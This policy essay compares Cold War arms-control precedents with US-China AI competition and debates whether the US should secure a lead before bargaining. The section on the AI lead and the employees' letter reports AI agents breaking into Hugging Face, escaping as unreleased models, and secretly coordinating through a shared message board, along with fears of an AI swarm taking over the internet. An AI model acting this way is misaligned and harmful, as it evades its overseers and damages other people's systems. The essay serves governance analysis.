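The Pugwash conferences are the closest Cold War equivalent of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They are named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists met in July 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called on scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Three came from the Soviet Union and one from China. The conferences were, at least officially, what are now called Track 2 talks.

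At a Pugwash meeting in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested monitoring underground nuclear tests with sealed, automatic earthquake detectors in each other's countries, which would reduce the need for inspectors. Khrushchev soon offered to accept three of these "black boxes" and two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted at least seven inspections, and talks on a complete ban broke down. The scientists had narrowed the disagreement, but the treaty the governments signed did not cover underground tests.

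The ABM Treaty is better evidence of scientists' influence. From about 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash and related meetings that missile defences would make the arms race worse. Their Soviet colleagues were doubtful at first, because defending a city seemed harmless. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument when President Johnson's team put it to him in 1967, but his government signed a treaty based on it five years later.

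Scholars disagree about how much the scientists contributed to this change. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts did change Soviet policy, but that their effect depended on whether scientists could reach the top leaders. Emanuel Adler gave more credit to the American experts who had worked out the theory of arms control, which reached Moscow partly through Pugwash. A simpler explanation is that by 1972 the Soviet defences around Moscow looked weak and the United States was building its own system, which could have led a Soviet leader to want a limit without any influence from Pugwash.

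Pugwash seems to have given the two governments a shared vocabulary and some technical options, which they used when it suited them. The Nobel Committee gave Pugwash and one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat, the Peace Prize in 1995, but the prize is weak evidence of Pugwash's influence. Soviet participants needed their government's permission to attend, and some Western critics accused the movement of serving Moscow.

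### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), to eradicate it worldwide. The Soviet Union had just returned to the WHO after years away, and other countries approved its proposal partly to show that they were pleased, according to the account of D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who later ran the campaign, in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013). The WHO's regional body for the Americas had already voted in 1950 to start regional eradication, according to *Re-assessing the Foundations*, a history of the programme's early years.

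The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but cases could still arrive from abroad. In 1958 it offered the WHO 25 million doses of vaccine. *40 Years without Smallpox* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2017) reports that 45 countries used more than 1.5 billion Soviet doses over the next 20 years. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov work at VECTOR, a Russian state virology institute, and might be inclined to stress their country's part, but Henderson also credits Moscow with the proposal.

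The smallpox eradication programme made very little progress for about seven years because the WHO had little money for it and few countries volunteered any. Countries were free-riding, since each would benefit from eradication whether or not it paid. In 1966 the World Health Assembly debated a ten-year plan for three days and approved a budget of $2.4 million a year with 60 votes, two more than required.

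The United States had at first opposed the plan and got involved almost by accident. American officials were preparing to vaccinate children in West Africa against measles, at $1.75 a dose. Henderson thought this was a bad idea because the countries could never afford to continue. He suggested adding smallpox vaccine, which cost one or two cents a dose, and extending the programme to 18 countries. This would cost $35 million over five years, compared with the original budget of $7 million. To his surprise, President Johnson's administration accepted the whole proposal.

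The campaign still faced dishonest reporting, though not from the superpowers. Officials in India sometimes delayed or altered reports, so 130,000 health workers searched villages and eventually every house. At first they found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. Officials in Somalia refused to report cases until they became epidemics. Independent laboratories found that perhaps 80% or more of the vaccine intended for the programme in 1967 was seriously substandard. By 1973 all the vaccine met the required standards, and the number of countries where smallpox was endemic had fallen from 31 to five. The last natural case appeared in Merka, Somalia, on 26 October 1977.

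Smallpox eradication did not require either superpower to restrain itself. Both wanted the virus gone, and a Soviet dose given in India protected Americans whatever Moscow's other intentions were. The same was true of polio vaccine. *Vaccine Diplomacy*, a history of scientific cooperation on vaccines, describes how the American Albert Sabin and the Soviet virologist Mikhail Chumakov developed an oral vaccine between 1956 and 1959 and tested it on 10 million Soviet children. These cases support sharing safety methods, but they provide little evidence about whether rivals would keep to limits on AI.

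### Biological weapons

While Soviet vaccine was helping to wipe out smallpox, the Soviet military was preparing to use the virus as a weapon.

The United States ended its offensive germ weapons programme in 1969, giving up the capacity to produce 650 tons of agent a month. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but gives nobody the power to inspect. American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspections on its territory. According to Cross (2021), a biological weapons specialist, the chief American negotiator called the convention a "gentleman's agreement".

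Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet government decided at about this time to do nearly the opposite of what Nixon had done. In 1973 and 1974, after signing the convention, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian biotechnology business. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites. He estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 at military sites. Other estimates put Biopreparat's staff at 30,000 to 40,000. The Soviet government intended to use smallpox and plague in attacks on enemy cities.

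Western governments mostly missed the Soviet biological weapons programme for 15 years. They had closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after 1972 because they thought the problem was solved. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, yet a senior British official called the threat "nebulous" that year. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. British and American experts first visited some of the sites in January 1991, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

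The Soviet Union had at least two motives for cheating. One, according to Davis, was that Soviet leaders did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up biological weapons, and considered the treaty worthless. The United States may have encouraged this belief. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely suggested the United States had a secret programme. If this belief was the main motive, the two countries were in something like an assurance game, and evidence of American restraint might have changed Soviet behaviour.

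But the Soviet Union also expected a military advantage. Yuri Ovchinnikov, its most influential biomedical scientist of the 1970s, wanted to use genetic engineering to make more effective biological agents, and the programme was cheap compared with nuclear weapons. If this was its main motive, proof that the United States had disarmed would have made cheating more attractive. The evidence doesn't show which motive mattered more.

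The success of the cooperative campaign against smallpox probably also increased what a state could gain by secretly keeping the virus as a weapon. After 1980, the WHO advised countries to stop vaccinating, and people gradually lost their immunity.

Inspections would have made cheating riskier but might not have prevented it. The leaders of the Soviet programme expected arms control to become more intrusive, so they planned for small, mobile production plants that inspectors could not find. Ordinary vaccine factories can also use the same equipment as weapons factories. Negotiators eventually drafted an inspection system, but the Bush administration rejected it in 2001. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reports that American officials found 37 serious problems in the text. They thought inspections would expose trade secrets and legitimate defence research without stopping a determined cheat.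 Other governments thought the draft struck a reasonable balance.

Inspections can also leave governments too suspicious. Iraq had signed the convention and later built germ weapons, including missile warheads that it deployed in 1990. United Nations inspectors then spent years in the country, but Davis wrote in 1999 that they had no confidence that Iraq had given up its programme. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s and abandoned the programme a few years later. Iraq's long record of lying made its later denials hard to believe, and the inspectors could not prove that nothing was left to find.

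Critics of cooperation with China have good reason to cite Biopreparat. The Soviet government publicly signed a treaty, broke it on an enormous scale and kept the secret for over a decade, even though the program had tens of thousands of employees. But the same government also supplied over a billion doses of effective vaccine. A state's general trustworthiness may therefore matter less than what it would gain by breaking a particular agreement and whether anyone would notice. The Soviet record is also only indirect evidence about China, which has a different government and different interests.

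### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined, and the member countries later agreed to phase out the gases.

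A thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer everywhere, so every country had some reason to fear the same harm. A few countries and companies made most of the CFCs, so only a few parties mattered at the start. Eventually, though, nearly every country had to join, because production could otherwise have moved to countries outside the agreement. To prevent this, the negotiators required members to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later to stop exporting to them as well. A country that stayed out would lose access to most of the market. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a shared fund to help them replace CFCs.

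Industry resisted at first. DuPont, an American company and the largest producer of CFCs, began supporting international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making the chemicals. It could expect to earn money from the replacements, and a ban in the United States alone would have helped its foreign competitors.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

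There was also a serious case of cheating involving China. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, after production was supposed to have stopped. Other researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace between 40% and 60% of the increase to eastern China, where some factories had been using the gas to make insulating foam. China's government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply by 2019. It is unclear how much officials had known. Enforcement seems to have worked because scientists outside China could collect evidence from the air without asking permission. The companies had been using the gas to save money, so the Chinese state had little reason to defend them.

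### Where AI differs

People with very different aims compare AI with nuclear weapons, and they draw on different parts of that history. The IDAIS scientists cite cooperation during the Cold War as a reason for cooperating now. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Supporters of a race use the comparison too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that a US congressional commission on China called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

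People who want an example of success more often cite smallpox and ozone. The Future of Life Institute gave its annual award in 2020 to Zhdanov and the American epidemiologist William Foege, and in 2021 to three people who helped save the ozone layer. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) compares export controls and agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its main lesson is that AI agreements would need strong verification, perhaps including visits to data centres and access to code, and would have to balance this against privacy.

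Critics reject the nuclear comparison because the technologies are so different. Hatz agrees that they differ but thinks the comparison is still useful, since it also shows what will probably not work. Her sample may favour this view because she included only studies that drew recommendations for AI from a nuclear case or theory, so people who thought the comparison was pointless are less likely to appear.

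Four differences matter most.

Governments built nuclear weapons themselves, but private companies build frontier AI, so a president who signs an AI agreement must then make several rich companies follow it. This can work, since governments managed to regulate CFCs, which private companies also made. But governments could measure CFC production fairly easily. They know much less about what an unreleased AI model can do, and often depend on its developer to tell them.

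Software is also easy to copy. A country that wants a second bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, while someone who steals a model's weights can make a thousand copies in an afternoon. Some of the researchers Hatz reviews propose controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies make the best ones. They admit that chips are harder to detect, since they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no nuclear equivalent. In this respect AI is more like a pathogen, which also multiplies from a small sample. That is not encouraging, because the agreement on pathogens was the one that failed.

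AI also offers far larger commercial gains than warheads or CFCs did. Warheads earn nothing, and limiting them saves money. Refrigerators worked nearly as well without CFCs. More capable AI has no obvious substitute, and it could improve medicine, business and weapons. A government that accepted a cap would give up medical and commercial benefits it wants, as well as weapons it hopes never to use.

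Finally, nobody has agreed on a threshold of danger for AI. The test ban prohibited explosions, the ABM Treaty limited the number of interceptors, and the Montreal Protocol lists chemicals. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* includes clear lines like these among the conditions that help arms control succeed. Even a numerical limit can lead to disputes. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about how to measure an explosion from a distance, and the treaty did not take effect until December 1990. A limit on what an AI system can do would be much harder to define, because developers sometimes discover a model's abilities only after they have trained it.

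Governments also lack a shared experience of an AI disaster. Several studies in Hatz's review contrast disagreement about AI with the reaction to Hiroshima. Others observe that the shock of the bomb led leaders between 1944 and 1951 to seriously discuss plans that would normally have seemed naive. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the Montreal Protocol followed the discovery of the ozone hole. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much smaller shock. A larger one might bring governments together, though the Baruch Plan failed less than two years after Hiroshima.

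### Which features predicted success

The answers to the four questions are simplified here, and historians would argue about some of them.

| Agreement | Same fear? | Could others see cheating? | Who had to agree | Gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Nothing to hide | Two states | None | Leaders used it in later crises |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes, from debris | Mainly two states | Small | Both kept it, and tested underground |
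| SALT I and ABM, 1972 | Largely | Yes, by satellite | Two states | Small | Mostly kept, but warheads multiplied |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes, at once | Two navies | Almost none | Lasted through the Cold War |
| Smallpox, 1958–77 | Yes | Partly | Nearly all states | Little, beyond free-riding | Eradication |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | No | No | Mainly two states | Possibly large | Soviet Union cheated for over 15 years |
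| Ozone, 1987 | Yes | Yes, from air samples | Few producers, then all states | Modest | Near-complete phase-out |

The number of parties to an agreement is a surprisingly poor predictor of its success. The two agreements that needed almost every country did very well, while the Biological Weapons Convention failed because of one of its main sponsors. When many countries are involved, some can free-ride and producers have somewhere to move, but money and trade restrictions can reduce both problems.

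The last feature, what a cheat could gain, matters most in combination with whether others could see the cheating. Where the gain was small, as with smallpox, imperfect monitoring was good enough. Where a violation would have had some military value, as with missiles, satellites made cheating risky. The biological weapons agreement had neither a small gain from cheating nor adequate monitoring. The less likely cheating is to be noticed, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. In the earlier two-state game, at the lower level of risk, the penalty had to exceed 6.2, assuming the other state always noticed. If it notices half the time, the penalty must exceed 12.4. If it notices one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 62, and few governments could credibly threaten one that large.

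Seven cases can't prove a rule, and the successful ones tend to have several helpful features, so it's hard to tell which of them mattered. States also tend to sign agreements they already expect to keep. The nuclear agreements may have lasted partly because they required so little. But the pattern fits what one would expect, and it has different implications for different kinds of cooperation on AI.

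A channel for warning about AI incidents would be similar to the hotline. Both governments want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, and neither gains much by refusing to talk, although either might stay silent to avoid embarrassment. Shared rules for how AI agents behave around each other's military or critical networks would be closer to the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Such rules would be harder to apply than the ones at sea, because a captain can see which navy's ship cut across his bow, while it can take weeks to find out who launched a cyberattack.

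Sharing safety methods resembles the smallpox campaign, as long as the methods don't also make models more capable. Keeping dangerous biological abilities away from terrorists also resembles it, unless a government wants those abilities for itself, as the Soviet Union did.

Joint limits on frontier AI currently look most like the Biological Weapons Convention. A country that cheated could gain a great deal, much of the work can look like ordinary business, and it is not clear that both governments fear the same harm. More evidence of danger could bring their fears closer together, and better monitoring could make cheating easier to detect. The missile agreements worked because silos were too big to hide from satellites, so the prospects for limits on AI depend heavily on whether large data centres, or the chips inside them, would be similarly hard to hide.

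## Whether to secure a lead before bargaining

Even if data centres were as easy to monitor as missile silos, the United States would still have to decide when to negotiate. It could bargain with Beijing now, or first try to widen its companies' lead over China's. People who think advanced AI could be catastrophic disagree about which is better, largely because they expect different things to happen to whoever builds it first.

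### Four positions

Some want the United States to win the AI race and set the terms afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage and fears that a dictatorship could use it to conquer the world. He also argues that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". The worst danger, in his view, comes from a close race in which neither side dares to stop and check its systems. A country that was a year ahead could spend part of that year on safety and still finish first. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, since a leader whose rivals know its position takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows.

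American officials who want to win usually argue more simply that any slowdown helps China. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (German Marshall Fund, *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*) and called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). David Sacks, who has advised him on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*). Democrats can sound similar. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it "will fall behind everywhere" (quoted in Lawfare).

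Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead partly so that it can give up some of that lead to work on safety. An official who opposes every slowdown would never do this. In practice, Trump's administration is less absolute than he is in his posts, because it has set up a nominally voluntary review of new models before release.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed keeping the lead and seeking a deal at the same time. Two things had changed his mind about speed. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. His plan has three steps:

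1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make each model safe while training continues. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves.

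Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would see a rival's rush to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival and would sabotage the effort. It might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and eventually bomb data centres. If both governments expect this, neither has much reason to rush. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want to make it more stable, for instance by building data centres far from cities.

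If they are right, a large lead is less valuable than it looks, because the rival may attack before the leader can use it. Two months before the paper appeared, Wang paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That message is hard to reconcile with the paper's prediction that a rival would sabotage a country's attempt to win.

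The sabotage theory also depends on a recognisable line between ordinary development and a rush to build superintelligence. Unlike a nuclear missile launch, which is unmistakable, a training run that leads to superintelligence might look much like the one before it. If AI systems already help to build their successors, as Amodei believes, it is unclear what would prompt Beijing to act. And an attack on a data centre might delay the developer by only a few months if it kept a copy of the model elsewhere.

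Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want both countries to halt together. They think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so an American one would kill Americans as surely as a Chinese one would. In their view, neither country would gain by building one first, and a lead is useful only because it leaves a little more time to agree on a halt. The website of the campaign group PauseAI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, similarly calls for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign.

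A joint halt avoids giving away a lead, but it has other dangers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is sympathetic to restraint but warns that international limits could concentrate power over AI in a few hands or unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments.

The dispute is therefore partly about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Someone who thinks the winner would control it has good reason to want a lead, but someone who thinks nobody would control it has almost no reason to want one. Amodei is in between, because he believes developers can make advanced AI safe if they have enough time.

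### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because researchers measure different things. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, relies mainly on Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch finds that Chinese models are about seven months behind the American frontier on average, but it dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to get nine.

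Some lower figures from 2026 are narrower in scope. Epoch put open models about four months behind closed ones, a comparison of kinds of model rather than countries. The UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind, but only on cyber tasks.

The gap would probably be wider if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that this advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. There is little evidence for the second estimate. Chinese companies also benefit from published research and from training data that becomes much cheaper after a few months, so distillation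 probably doesn't account for all of the recovered time.

### What the lead can pay for

Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. A year or two is longer than most estimates of the lead over China, so pausing for that long would lose the lead unless China paused too.

The table shows what would happen if American companies stopped completely while Chinese companies carried on at their present speed.

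| How the lead is measured | Lead now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| By public releases | 7 months | China 5 months ahead | China 17 months ahead |
| Allowing for unreleased American models | 9 months | China 3 months ahead | China 15 months ahead |
| If China could not learn from American models | 13 months | US 1 month ahead | China 11 months ahead |

Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't change how much progress the United States can give up before China catches up. With a seven-month lead and American development at half speed, China would catch up after 14 months instead of seven, but the United States would still have given up seven months of progress. Amodei accepts this, saying in a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull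 ahead".

The United States may be in a better position than the top row suggests, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. If American development stopped, Chinese companies could use existing American models to catch up, perhaps in about seven months, but those models could not take them any further. If they would need 13 months to pass the American level by themselves, the United States could just about stop for one year without falling behind, but not for two. This reasoning relies on rough estimates and assumes that Chinese computing power keeps growing as before. mtslive's *America First* also argues that the United States might be able to slow down alone, because doing so would slow its followers too.

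Smaller measures would reduce the American lead by much less. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each halving of American computing power would reduce the lead by about three months. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the rules most safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%.

Companies could also finish models at the usual speed but delay their release for an extra six months of testing. Chinese companies would then wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. The delay would help prevent misuse by the public but would do less to prevent loss of control, because an unreleased model can also escape, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

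In all these figures, a month of progress is a fixed amount. If AI is now speeding up its own development, a seven-month lead in 2027 could represent far more progress than one in 2025. That would make the lead more valuable, but also more dangerous to use for going faster.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase Amodei later borrowed. The letter was more cautious than his essay. Its signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They also wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

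The signatories asked for a way to slow or stop AI development, but left open when it should be used. Building it gives up almost none of the American lead, so both people who wanted to keep the lead and people who wanted a halt could sign. An official who thinks slowing down is always a mistake might still object that governments tend to use the tools they have.

The letter started an argument about whether such preparation made sense. In his blog post on that debate, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi writes that many people became more worried when they learned that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board. OpenAI discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. This is a good argument for preparing early, since a company that discovers a problem this late may not have time to work out how to slow down.

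Supporters of a slowdown disagree about who should go first. The AI Futures Project published a plan that put international coordination before serious American regulation, but now thinks it may be better to regulate at home first. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) instead urged the two governments to discuss the subject in their talks that September. Either approach could work for a short slowdown, but a two-year one would probably require China to take part.

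### Export controls and talks

The same arithmetic explains why Amodei wants both export controls and talks. If he needs 12 to 24 months and the lead provides 7 to 9, he is 3 to 17 months short. He can make up the difference by widening the lead, persuading China to slow down as well, or both.

Chips are the main way to widen the lead. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei also wants the government to stop chip smuggling and unauthorized distillation. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic favored locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months and suggested that this would also help safety talks with Chinese experts. That lead would be just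 long enough to provide the time Amodei wants.

The controls are far from complete. Trump has been willing to sell China the H200, although Beijing has avoided buying it in order to build up its own chip industry. Chinese companies can rent American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Tighter rules could lead Beijing to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

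Chip controls slow Chinese companies down, but may also make Chinese models less safe. Industry observers told Reuters, in a report carried by CTV News, that many Chinese companies lack the computing power for extensive safety training and use what they have to make models more capable.

Chinese officials and state media think the controls contradict the offer to cooperate. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". It also accused him of wanting to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A senior Chinese security official complained in an essay the same weekend that "certain nations" were using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

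The Chinese government has an obvious interest in ending the chip controls, and the charge of exclusion is unfair to an essay that calls for cooperation with China. But the rest of the complaint has some merit. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had used almost the same phrase in June about an earlier essay, in which Amodei described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies. If both countries slowed down equally while the controls stayed in place, China would be agreeing to remain behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026), two American supporters of a deal, think Beijing would never accept that.

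Controls and talks can coexist. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over missiles while restricting trade in sensitive technology. But they were roughly equal in missiles, and their treaties did not require either side to accept a lasting disadvantage.

### The Moonshot dispute

In July 2026, US officials accused Moonshot AI of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Bessent warned of sanctions, and the Commerce Department was investigating whether companies like Moonshot had obtained American chips illegally. Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreigners' use of Chinese models in retaliation. The two governments were planning AI talks for September. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said that retaliation could "scuttle" those talks and the Trump-Xi summit.

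The dispute came about a week after Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to contain the attack by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on American models got in the way of its defence. The quarrel over Chinese AI threatened talks on preventing loss-of-control incidents in the same month that Chinese AI had helped an American company deal with a real one.

American companies also had a commercial interest, and OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied in Washington against cheaper Chinese models. Sacks claimed that the leading American companies wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition" and said that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop". The accusation could still be true. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless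 and said that many AI companies use distillation.

Distillation matters to the argument over a lead, whatever the truth about Kimi K3. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba's campaign involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models and focused on software engineering, the skill an AI system most needs to help build its successor. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, they might add months to the American lead without any new chip controls.

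Competition made the talks fragile, but they continued, and the September summit took place. In the week before the summit, the administration had still not imposed sanctions over distillation. That restraint may be part of the reason the summit went ahead, so the outcome doesn't show that the fears were exaggerated. Washington may also have competed less hard because it wanted the talks.

### Bargaining power or a reason to race

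A lead gives the United States bargaining power only if it is prepared to trade something that China wants. Goldstein and Salib suggest using "the threat of throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. This would work only if Beijing believed that the pressure would ease once it agreed. Amodei wants talks "while also holding the line on export controls", which would rule out one of the most valuable concessions.

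He has a good reason for this, since the United States cannot take back a chip after selling it, but China could break a promise to slow down at any time. Rented computing power might be a better concession, because an American company could give Chinese customers access to chips in a data centre it controlled and cut them off if China broke the agreement. Chinese companies could still use the chips to make progress in the meantime, so the arrangement would need limits on what they trained.

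There is some historical evidence for both sides. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have left the American nuclear lead in place for a time. It accepted the ABM Treaty, perhaps partly because the United States was building missile defences of its own. But in 1972, unlike under the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to limit its own program immediately in return for similar Soviet limits.

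Being nearly level can also be a reason to negotiate. LawAI compares the race to one in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts near the finish line might accept those rules, but two equal runners should both want to call off the race. A deal would therefore be good for both countries, but that doesn't make either of them stop racing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, nearly level states are also the most likely to race, so an agreement might be hardest to reach when it would be most useful.

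The weakest part of the case for waiting is that nobody can say how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. She thinks people fear China more than the evidence warrants. Chinese AI companies are short of chips rather than power, for example, yet people point to China's electricity supply. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, yet people also point to scientists returning to China. If such worries are always a reason to discount a measured lead, the United States will never consider its lead large enough to start bargaining.

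The current lead probably gives the United States some influence over China and a few months in which it can take precautions alone without falling behind. Trying to make the lead permanent would weaken that influence, because a government that expects to stay behind under any agreement has little to lose by racing. The United States doesn't need a larger lead to discuss incidents or share safety tests, since neither requires it to slow down. A joint slowdown of a year or two is harder because Beijing would have to want one for its own reasons, and that depends on how seriously people in China take the same dangers.

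## What Chinese scientists, companies and officials do about the same risks

Some people in China take the dangers very seriously. Andrew Yao, a co-founder of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that researchers had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". It is harder to tell whether such people affect what Chinese companies release or what the government requires.

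Official statements alone can't show whether a state sincerely wants restraint. In the two-state game, a state that had already decided to race would still be better off if its rival held back, so it would have good reason to sound cautious. A state that sincerely wanted restraint would say much the same. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Actions such as delaying a product, publishing an embarrassing test result or letting a regulator stop a release are better evidence when someone insincere would lose a lot by taking them.

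### A safety institute without its own budget

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), first appeared in public in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced CnAISDA's history in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

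Scientists and policy scholars with good foreign connections were the main advocates of a national AI safety institute. At a conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders included an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in their plans for the next five years, without saying which risks they meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some put up websites that presented them as China's institute. Several existing institutions eventually formed a network, so the government did not have to choose between them.

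The association's members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. One of these, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little background in AI and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suspect it may be there to represent economic development interests. The best-known people are Yao, the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Xue and Zeng also appeared at a US Senate panel in 2026. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, isn't listed on the association's website but has been its main public champion.

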